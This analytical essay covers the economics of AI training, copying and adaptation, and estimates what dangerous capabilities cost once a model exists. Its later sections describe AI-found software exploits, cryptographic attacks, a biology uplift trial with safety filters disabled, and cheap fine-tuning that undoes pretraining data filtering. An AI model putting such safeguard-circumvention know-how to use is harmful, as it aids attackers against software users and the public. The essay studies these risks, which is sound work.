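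This is a good argument about local skills, but we can infer little from the spending about what developers expect. A company that thought its models would learn Excel unaided in two years might still buy data to teach them now, so that it could sell that ability sooner.

Evidence on transfer is mixed. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that practice in mathematics barely changed scores in coding and science, and a founder interviewed by Barber and Denain also said that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others. But Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, noted that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, though OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. It had learned to zoom in, reason about what it saw and run calculations, and the new task used all three skills.

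The 2026 results are more favourable to the developers. In the experiment by Šnajdr and colleagues, practice at translating with a dictionary and grammar carried over to languages outside the training data. GPT-6 Astra's success in the private ARC-AGI-3 games suggests wider transfer, unless practice on similar games explains it. In both the photograph and dictionary cases, the new task required a general procedure the model had already practised. Practising mathematics may teach a model fewer such procedures for answering chemistry questions.

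Ord had expected less transfer, guessing that reinforcement learning would make language models very good at the skills developers chose but bring fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. DeepMind's early game-playing programs had reached superhuman scores, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another, and a program that beat everyone at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. Those programs had no pretraining, however, so they had little general knowledge for practice to build on.

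Patel finds another hint in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short inputs may perform worse on long ones. If practice doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it seems unlikely to carry over from office work to founding a company. Patel admits that this may read too much into the remark, which was about input length.

### Skills that nobody can replay

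Developers may be unable to train some skills into a model, however much data they buy. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as automatically scored. A task is grindable if many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because a developer can copy an unfinished program a thousand times and have a different copy of the model work on each one.

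Patel uses this to explain why models improved more slowly at computer use, meaning operating ordinary software and websites by clicking and typing. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has already blocked most AI agents and sued the company Perplexity over one that shops for its users.

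Developers get around this by building copies of the websites, though one researcher told Barber and Denain that many are too buggy to be useful. Riley reports that a startup Mercor bought in July had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, and Patel expects rapid progress when models can write accurate copies themselves. So money and programming can make computer-use tasks replayable. But computer use is only weak evidence that the lack of replay was the obstacle, since Patel mentions two other possible causes: models see less good visual data in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of input.

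The argument is stronger for winning an election, building a business or arguing a case in court. The result takes months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether it mattered. A developer could build a simulated election, but a model trained in it would learn what works in the simulation, which may not work in a real election. Patel concludes that a model has to learn these skills the way people do, from a small amount of real experience.

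A model might also practice in its own simulation, as EfficientZero does with Atari games. Patel calls this "dreaming" and considers it much more speculative outside games, because a town's restaurant trade is far harder to simulate than *Pac-Man*.

### The restaurant example

In an online argument with Greenblatt about a case of this kind, Byrnes observed that people who expect language models to reach human-level ability describe learning in an odd way. When asked how an AI would learn to run a restaurant, they suggest collecting emails and files from many successful owners and fine-tuning on them, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human owner has learned the business that way. Both approaches are research projects, and Byrnes worries that such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist.

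Greenblatt agreed that the difference is real but expected it to have little effect on how fast AI progresses. He argued that people would also gain from building training data for themselves, and would do it far more often if everyone could use what one person learned. He thought a human-level AI probably wouldn't need a simulated restaurant, though it might build one anyway if the improvement was worth the cost.

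Byrnes accepted that if the research were always quick, cheap and possible, its difference from human learning wouldn't affect the speed of progress. So they disagree mainly about how often S is affordable. It plainly is for the office tasks in Barber and Denain's price list. Byrnes has the better case for a restaurant, where a season's trading happens only once, unless a model can learn from the first few weeks as a new manager does.

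Byrnes also called the term "sample efficiency" misleading, because people often do things that nobody has done before, with no samples. Greenblatt replied that when a task does involve learning, we can still compare how much a person and an AI learn from the same experience.

Greenblatt forecast more broadly, in the earlier response to Patel, that AI would automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. Developers would make up for slow learning with more environments, more computation and more data than any person could use. A reader's comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* imagines the AIs doing this themselves. Tens of thousands of copies would identify which skills they lacked, build the environments and train on them. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn a job sooner. The reader added that they couldn't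 learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

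## What changes when one trained model runs as many copies?

A developer can load a trained model's weights onto thousands of machines and run all the copies at once, each starting with everything the model learned in training. A medical school, by contrast, has to teach every doctor separately. The amortized count can therefore spread pretraining over copies instead of skills, and the gap with human learning then seems to disappear.

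### Thirty trillion tokens among 150,000 copies

Suppose that 150,000 copies of a model are running, and that the developer pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. Each copy's share is

30,000,000,000,000 / 150,000 = 200,000,000 tokens

*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that one person hears and reads 200 million tokens by adulthood. At that rate, 150,000 workers would take in 30 trillion tokens in total. Training one model on 30 trillion tokens and running 150,000 copies of it would supply the same number of workers from the same amount of data.

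A pretraining bill of $500 million comes to about $3,300 a copy, far less than the cost of educating a professional. Patel accepts this argument. He imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would reach retirement age with most of the reading still to do, and even a fully trained programmer could work on only one project at a time. An AI developer can pay to train a model this way because it recovers the cost over billions of sessions.

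Dividing the pretraining tokens by the number of copies gives the amortized pretraining cost per copy, but doesn't measure how well any copy learns. Every copy was trained on all 30 trillion tokens, not just its 200 million share. If the developer buys more machines and runs 300,000 copies, each share falls to 100 million tokens, but the weights are the same and no copy learns any faster. With 300 million copies, each share would be 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, but the model would still have learned English from the full 30 trillion.

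The 150,000 people would also know different things, since they would have had different upbringings. The copies all have the same knowledge and gaps, so if one misreads a contract clause, the others probably will too.

With n copies, the count per copy is P/n + a. As n grows, P/n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a, the marginal count. Someone who expects a vast number of copies can therefore get nearly the same figure as someone who ignores pretraining.

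### Better copies as well as more of them

Many copies can use the same text, but each needs its own computing power. A developer with a limited number of chips therefore has to choose between training a better model and running more copies of the current one. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu modelled this choice for Epoch AI in March 2025.

In their model, T is the computation spent on training, I is the computation spent on running copies, and f(T, I) is the output, such as lines of code of a given quality. They make two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much:

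f(T, I) = g(T) · I

The second is that a developer can save on training by spending more on running the model, or the reverse, and get the same output:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

If c is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs ten times as much computation to do the same work. Developers can trade computation in training against computation in use in several ways. They can train a small model on far more text than usual, as Meta did with Llama 3-70B, so that each answer takes less computation. Or they can use less computation in training and run the model many times on each problem, keeping the best attempt.

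The two assumptions are enough to fix the shape of f. Setting x equal to T in the second gives f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c). By the first, this equals g(1) · I · T^c, and g(1) is a constant, so

output ∝ I · T^c

Doubling both kinds of computation therefore multiplies output by 2 · 2^c, or 2^(1+c). Epoch AI illustrates this with a developer that starts with 10^26 operations for each purpose. With c at 1, the possibilities are:

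| | Training (10^26 operations) | Running (10^26 operations) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as many copies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice as much training | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Twice the computation produces four times the output, because the developer runs more copies and each copy gets more done with its share of the chips. A company that doubles its human staff doesn't get the same gain, because training one employee for longer does nothing for the others. Doubling the number of people in a human economy more than doubles its output, but only because more researchers make more discoveries. AI workers could bring that benefit too, on top of the gain from copying.

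Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, "with substantial uncertainty". Doubling both would multiply output by 2.8 if c were 0.5, and by 5.7 if it were 1.5. Any value above zero gives increasing returns, so the existence of increasing returns is much more certain than their size.

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that developers can usually trade training compute against running compute over only a few orders of magnitude. They show that this limit matters less than it might seem, because a developer can scale both together and keep the ratio between them within a narrow band. Even then, returns can't increase forever. Taken far enough, the formula implies that a model could produce a token with less than one operation, which is impossible. At some point extra training also stops improving performance on a given task. They conclude that increasing returns would last for some number of doublings,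 but they don't say how many. They also set aside the fall in prices that a large increase in output would cause.

They then imagine an economy in which AIs make computer chips and every new chip goes back into training or running AIs. If K is the stock of chips and q the fraction used for training:

dK/dt = (1 − q) · K · T^c

dT/dt = q · K

Each doubling of the chips also doubles T, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. If c is 1, half the chips are used for training, and K and T both start at 1, the exact solution has the stock of chips growing at 50% per unit of time at first and becoming infinite after about 3.14 units. No real economy can do that, and Epoch AI calls many of the assumptions unrealistic, including that chips never wear out and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers.

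Outside the toy economy, that last assumption is reasonable for copies that write code from the same instructions. But it is less reasonable if every new copy has to learn how a new workplace does things, because the formula has no term for what a copy must learn after training.

### How many copies the hardware can run

The number of copies depends on how much computing power is available to run them, and training a large model already requires a great deal. In 2022 the writer Holden Karnofsky used this fact to estimate how many copies could follow the first human-level AI. His essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes that such a model takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training would then run the model for

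10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with a world working-age population of about 5 billion. He adds that it is only a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

The figure depends on guesses about how much computation it would take to train the model and to run each copy. Karnofsky assumed, for the sake of the example, that the model would arrive around 2036. If a copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would be 30 million copies. The 10^26 operations used to train the model in Epoch AI's example would run only about 32,000 copies for a year, at the computation per copy that Karnofsky assumed. But training usually takes less than a year, so the same hardware could run more copies at once. A cluster that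 completes 10^26 operations in 100 days could run about 116,000, not far from the 150,000 copies in the calculation about tokens.

Amodei makes a more recent version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a powerful future model and says the resources used to train it could run millions of instances, which matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow equipment or software might limit it. A million copies working ten times as fast as people would therefore do the work of ten million.

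Developers train models and run copies at the same time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and development and serving its roughly one billion users. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses the reported $4.1 billion spent on training in 2025 as the research figure and infers that about $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, went to running models. Both companies fall within Patel's range of 30% to 50% for the share that laboratories spend on running models.

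These shares are probably a little low for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies also sell OpenAI's models, and the estimate leaves out the computing power they used to run those models before 2026 because OpenAI did not pay for it.

An even split also maximizes output under the formula when c is 1, because for a fixed total, I · T^c is largest when T equals c times I. This match is weak support for the formula, because most research computation goes to experiments rather than to the models that developers release. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computation in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%.

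This affects both the total cost and the number of copies it is divided by. Final training runs cost about $480 million, or $3,200 for each of 150,000 copies, but a developer has to recover the whole $5 billion, or $33,000 per copy. Karnofsky's method bases the number of copies only on the hardware behind the final training run. If OpenAI's 2024 proportion still held in 2025, it used about ten times as much computation to run its models as it did for final training.

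The same chips also support more copies each year. The capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### What each workplace still has to teach

Every copy of a trained model starts with whatever is in the weights, but each still needs local adaptation to learn what is specific to its own workplace or user. The biologist who identified macrophages on slides had this problem, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently.

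The cost of adapting a model depends more on the number of workplaces than on the number of copies. An insurance firm that has collected 10,000 tokens of old letters can put them into the input of a hundred copies as easily as one, but another firm has to collect its own. If a model costs $500 million to develop and fitting it to each workplace takes $2,000 of staff time, the development cost per workplace falls to $2,000 once 250,000 workplaces use the model, while the fitting cost per workplace stays the same.

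| Copies | Workplaces | Development cost per copy | Local adaptation per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 100 | $3,333 | $1.33 |
| 150,000 | 150,000 | $3,333 | $2,000 |
| 15 million | 15 million | $33 | $2,000 |

In the last row, development adds almost nothing to the total cost, and local adaptation makes up 98% of it. Slow learning on site is therefore a bigger disadvantage for a model that works in many different places than for one whose copies mostly do the same job for one employer.

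A copy can learn quickly from material in its input, but it needs a lot of memory to do so. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In Llama 3-70B these take up 320 kilobytes per token, according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, amount to only 0.075 bits per token of pretraining data, so the input gets about 35 million times as much storage per token. Patel thinks this extra storage is why a model can learn from so few examples in its input. But after about 430,000 tokens the stored results take up as much memory as the model itself. Newer designs compress them, and Patel doesn't expect memory to be the main obstacle.

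The record disappears when the session ends. Unless the copy passes on what it learned, the next copy at the same workplace starts over, and copies elsewhere never benefit. Patel complains that laboratories throw away their most valuable data this way, because a model can learn only in use what customers want and which mistakes it tends to make.

One remedy is for the copy to write notes, which any number of other copies can read. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try the instrument once, write down what went wrong and hand the page to the next beginner. His view seems too pessimistic for some kinds of learning. GPT-6 Astra did well in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when it carried forward only its own notes, though it did better when it also kept its earlier reasoning. Notes can record the rules of a game or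 which supplier is always late, but they are probably worse at passing on a skill like recognizing macrophages by sight.

The other remedy is to put the lessons into the weights, where they take up no extra memory. This brings back the problem of sample efficiency, because training usually takes much more data than one user produces.

### Learning from use

Patel cites Cursor Tab, a programming tool feature that suggests the programmer's next edit, as a deployed system that does update its weights from use. It learns which suggestions people accept and handles over 400 million requests a day. A programmer making 1,000 requests a day would take about 1,100 years to make that many. All the requests train the model towards the same objective. Patel knows of no system that has learned different things for different users this way, and argues that one user's sessions don't contain enough data,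 though they might be plenty for a person to learn from.

The volume of requests doesn't show how much data Cursor needs, because a company with 400 million requests has no reason to find out whether 4 million would be enough. The lack of any system that learns separately for each user is better evidence for Patel's view, but companies may also avoid building one because storing and testing different weights for every customer is expensive.

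When all copies need to learn the same thing, they can make up for slow learning by pooling their experience. Suppose a skill takes a person 1,000 hours of practice and a model 1 million hours. The model is a thousand times less sample-efficient, but 150,000 copies practising at once would collect a million hours of experience in less than seven hours. Cursor Tab pools experience this way. Pooling can't help with the habits of one office, because only the copies in that office see them.

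Patel expects the two kinds of learning to merge by the end of 2027. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he describes an AI that works beside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train the shared model on what that copy learned, perhaps by self-distillation or by practice in simulations that the AI builds. Each user would then benefit from what copies learned while working with other users.

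Patel wants the training to keep only the few lessons that improve the work. Training the model to reproduce the record of the week wouldn't achieve this, just as people don't get better at a job by memorizing a transcript of each day. The training also has to preserve what the model already knew. A single week has to be enough to change the weights usefully, which Patel says today's methods can't do. His date is a guess about when researchers will solve that problem. Even if they do, some lessons would stay where they were learned, because a law firm is unlikely to let a shared model carry its methods to a rival.

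### Who avoids the cost of training

The developer pays for training and spreads the cost over many copies, but other people can run copies without paying any of that cost. The simplest way is to download a model whose developer has published the weights. For that user, P/n is zero even if n is 1, so they pay only for chips and local adaptation.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write that a developer who provides access to a model through its own servers can charge for use, watch for misuse and cut people off. Publishing the weights permanently gives up that control. Theft has the same effect, and the paper lists competitors, governments and major terrorist groups among those who might try it.

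Users of published weights get models that lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that in hacking and computer security, the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That is somewhat longer than the four-month general lag that Patel quotes.

A developer that relies on distillation still has to pretrain its own model, so it avoids only part of the cost. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel links distillation to the short lag on the grounds that a rival can collect answers through a public service but can't see a laboratory's training tricks.

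Distillation became a diplomatic issue in the autumn of 2026, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

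The short lag can't settle this, because shared data suppliers, published research and cheaper training would produce it too.

### Cheaper training for latecomers

Training a similar model also becomes much cheaper over time. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price.

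They break the fall in cost into two steps. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns those operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Operations per dollar doubled about every two years, and the operations needed for a given score on ImageNet halved every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of reaching that score about every six and a half months. At that pace, the cost would fall 160-fold over four years and 13-fold over two, close to the actual drops for the image classifier and GPT-3. If the same rates held for a $500 million model, someone else could match it for $50 million after 22 months and for $500,000 after about five and a half years. This is only an illustration, since the rate for algorithms comes from image recognition and may not apply to today's language models.

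Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They pair it with a performance effect: the same improvements let the biggest spender train a better model for the same money. The biggest spender is the first to reach the level of performance that a new ability requires. A medium-sized company follows some time later, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the leader has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can reach. They expect most dangerous abilities to spread in this order, with exceptions for some specialised models. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3.

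The leader's advantage grows when the largest companies increase their spending faster than everyone else or keep their best methods secret. It shrinks when performance on a task nears its maximum. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so almost no room for improvement remains and latecomers can catch up completely. Cheaper computation doesn't help a latecomer who lacks the data, so someone with a small budget has a reason to combine it with distillation.

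A latecomer with an equally good model may still have far fewer copies of it. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large developer could use its greater computing power to run more copies, or faster ones, for defence. Someone who downloads or steals a model avoids paying to train it but still needs chips to run each copy. Many chips are outside the leading laboratories, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

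## What did recent dangerous abilities cost once the model existed?

A dangerous ability is a skill that would let a model, or a person using it, cause serious and widespread harm. In the formula P/K + S + a, someone who already has a trained model and the chips to run it pays only a, the cost of the last step. Recent cases in computer security, cryptography and biology give some idea of how large a is, and a rougher idea of how much of each ability came from training the developer paid for specifically (S) and how much from general training (P).

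### Hacking with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had a similar model. An attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and an exploit, which is a working way to use that flaw to crash or control a machine. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

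They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute it to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. On that account, S was zero for hacking only because Anthropic had already spent money training a closely related skill. A developer that buys thousands of bug-fixing tasks to build a programming assistant also teaches the model much of what a hacker needs to know. The account doesn't list the tasks Anthropic used, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resembled hacking.

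The model needed no examples either. Its instructions were about a paragraph long and asked it to find a vulnerability in the program, and the researchers assigned each copy a different file. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. So a was zero when counted in examples, and nearly all of the cost was computation.

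The researchers ran the model 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p, which is $20,000 at $20 a run and one success in 1,000. The same runs produced several dozen lesser findings. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the average cost per finding was roughly $300 to $600.

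This sum depends on being able to tell which runs succeeded. When a flaw corrupts a program's memory, standard software detects the error automatically and almost never gives a false alarm. If an expert paid $100 an hour had to spend an hour checking each of the 1,000 reports instead, the checking would cost $100,000, five times as much as the runs.

In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, the model found many flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but it could not exploit any of them remotely. It did write exploits that work if the attacker already has an account on the machine.

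### What outside reviewers found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast, with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from one of those benchmarks, in which models had two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

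The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

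The best test of this is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because its maintainers had already scanned it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four others that were not real. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-audited one, but the result suggests that the low cost per finding on OpenBSD partly reflects how little anyone had previously spent on searching that code with AI. A fair comparison would give an older model the same $20,000 and 1,000 runs, but Epoch AI found no public evidence of that kind.

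### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found by Mythos Preview working with one researcher, that halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Leiden University, where part of the HAWK team works, also reported the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

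The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea too early, and another showed that it worked. Copies with the same weights can therefore still correct one another, because each follows a different line of reasoning.

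A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack extends well-known tools that other researchers had not applied as thoroughly, and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. The model reviewed the published research before it began. Pretraining and the papers in its input supplied the knowledge, and the $100,000 paid for a search through ways of combining it. Counting examples would leave out nearly all of that cost.

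Anthropic spent about as much on attacking AES, the encryption standard that protects much of the world's data. Cryptographers often study weakened versions of AES, and the model sped up the best attack on one of these by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far too slow to use and doesn't affect the full standard. The model's initial answer was that no improvement was possible, and the researcher contributed little beyond a few sentences prompting it to try for a better result.

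| Target | Result | Computation | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | under $20,000 | triggering a crash |
| FFmpeg, a video program | 16-year-old flaw and several others | about $10,000 | automatic error detection |
| HAWK | key strength halved | about $100,000 | running the attack on a small version |
| Weakened AES | attack 200 to 800 times faster | about $100,000 | two researchers, nearly a month |

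At $100 an hour, two researchers working full time for a month would add about $32,000 to the AES figure. An expert would need less time, since these two had to learn much of the subject first.

An attacker pays most of these sums only once, because they can reuse a written exploit on any machine that still has the flaw. The cost of discovering the exploit therefore spreads over all its uses, much as the cost of training does, although a patch can end those uses at any time.

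### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models help people do physical laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters on their answers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

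The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

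The trial could have missed a real effect. Its planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $21 at $15 per million, so money was not the obstacle. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check this.

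Practical knowledge that people seldom write down is a more likely obstacle. Someone growing cells has to recognise healthy ones by eye and handle them without contamination. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows the movements. Tests on a screen don't measure this practical knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, describes a study in which 10 people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered biology questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did programming tasks.

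But unwritten knowledge doesn't explain the whole pattern. Growing cells depends on it heavily, and the organisers had expected that task to be hard, yet 55% of the internet group succeeded. Models also seemed to help most with this task, and 69% of the group using them succeeded. They were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could correct those mistakes without laboratory experience, because they are errors in written information.

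The trial, which ended in August 2025, is good evidence that models at that time didn't make novices competent, despite scoring high on biology questions. Models have improved greatly since, so the trial is weak evidence about what a current model could do for novices.

### Removing knowledge before training

None of these cases compares models that differ only in their pretraining data, so they can't show how *a* would change if *P* were different. In a few studies that come close to testing this, researchers pretrain two versions of a model, one on the full data and one without the material on a sensitive subject, and then measure how much later training the second needs to match the first.

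For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering text on potentially dangerous biology out of the data for some of them. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects but much worse on that biology. They resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens about it, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could resist.

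That marginal count exceeds the 200 million tokens that Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood, but it is only about one 1,800th of the pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 300 million tokens as roughly the amount that undoes the filtering, and estimate that the computation would cost less than $100, assuming suitable data is at hand. They add that some people would lack the skill to do it.

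Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that read protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of pretraining, which made the models worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Later training restored the lost performance for about $14 of computation in a model with 650 million parameters, and for at most about $80 in the largest model, which had 3 billion.

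They suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but the results for their two largest models are inconclusive. The larger one needs 4.1 times as much computation per token, which alone would raise the cost from $14 to about $57. They estimate $47 to $79, so the amount of data needed may have hardly changed between the two, though it did rise between their smaller models.

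Filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing medical words and phrases wherever they occurred left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, leaving the model about as good as one trained with one 30th of the computation, probably because it still learned from some medical text in documents on other subjects.

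Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects, which in the main experiment included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, but stayed small on everything else. General training evidently does not make up for missing data on a subject, as the transfer gap would suggest. The protein models depended on even more specific data, since leaving out some families of viruses had little effect on their performance on the others.

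These experiments suggest that anyone who holds the relevant data can make up for its absence from P by increasing a, at little expense. Without the relevant text in P, the marginal count rises from almost nothing to hundreds of millions of tokens, but processing them costs less than a restaurant dinner for two. Most of the protection comes from how hard the data is to obtain. Protein data is not very hard to obtain, since most of the relevant sequences are public. It would be much harder to obtain data for a skill that only a few specialists have and have never written down.

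Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information in its input. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the removed subject when the input contained a passage with the answer. This requires only the passage, so the marginal adaptation cost, a, stays small for facts that are easy to find.

All four studies measure knowledge or prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and use models far smaller than the leading ones. A skill that combines many facts with judgement might be harder to restore than a test score.

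### How representative are these cases?

Computer security and cryptography are unusually favourable to AI. Public code and research papers supply a great deal of training data, which lowers the cost by reducing S. A computer can often check the result in seconds, which also lowers the cost because failures can be discarded at little expense. The cryptographer observes that many recent AI results in mathematics are similar, being either proofs that a computer can check or counterexamples that anyone can test. By contrast, a plan for a laboratory experiment may take weeks to test, and each failure uses up materials.

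Successes are also more likely than failures to become public. Anthropic mentions smaller improvements, of less than tenfold, against three other cryptographic algorithms, but gives no costs for them or for any attempts that found nothing. If it took ten $100,000 projects to produce one result as good as the HAWK attack, that result would have cost $1 million. But some successes also stay secret. In April, Carlini and colleagues had to withhold details of over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found, because nobody had fixed them yet.

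Little is public about the training data either. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they remove harmful material from pretraining data, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how well this worked. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues could switch off the filters on the models' answers, but they could not restore text that a developer had left out of pretraining. Some of the models' mistakes may therefore come from deliberate gaps in the data, and those mistakes would be weak evidence of how hard biology is for AI.

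Some feared abilities had not appeared in these tests. By July 2026 Anthropic had reported no attack on full AES, and in its April tests Mythos Preview could not break into the Linux kernel over a network. Scarce data does not explain either result well, since AES is one of the most studied ciphers in the world and anyone can read the Linux source code. Their designers built both to resist attack, and that seems to have mattered more than any lack of text to learn from.

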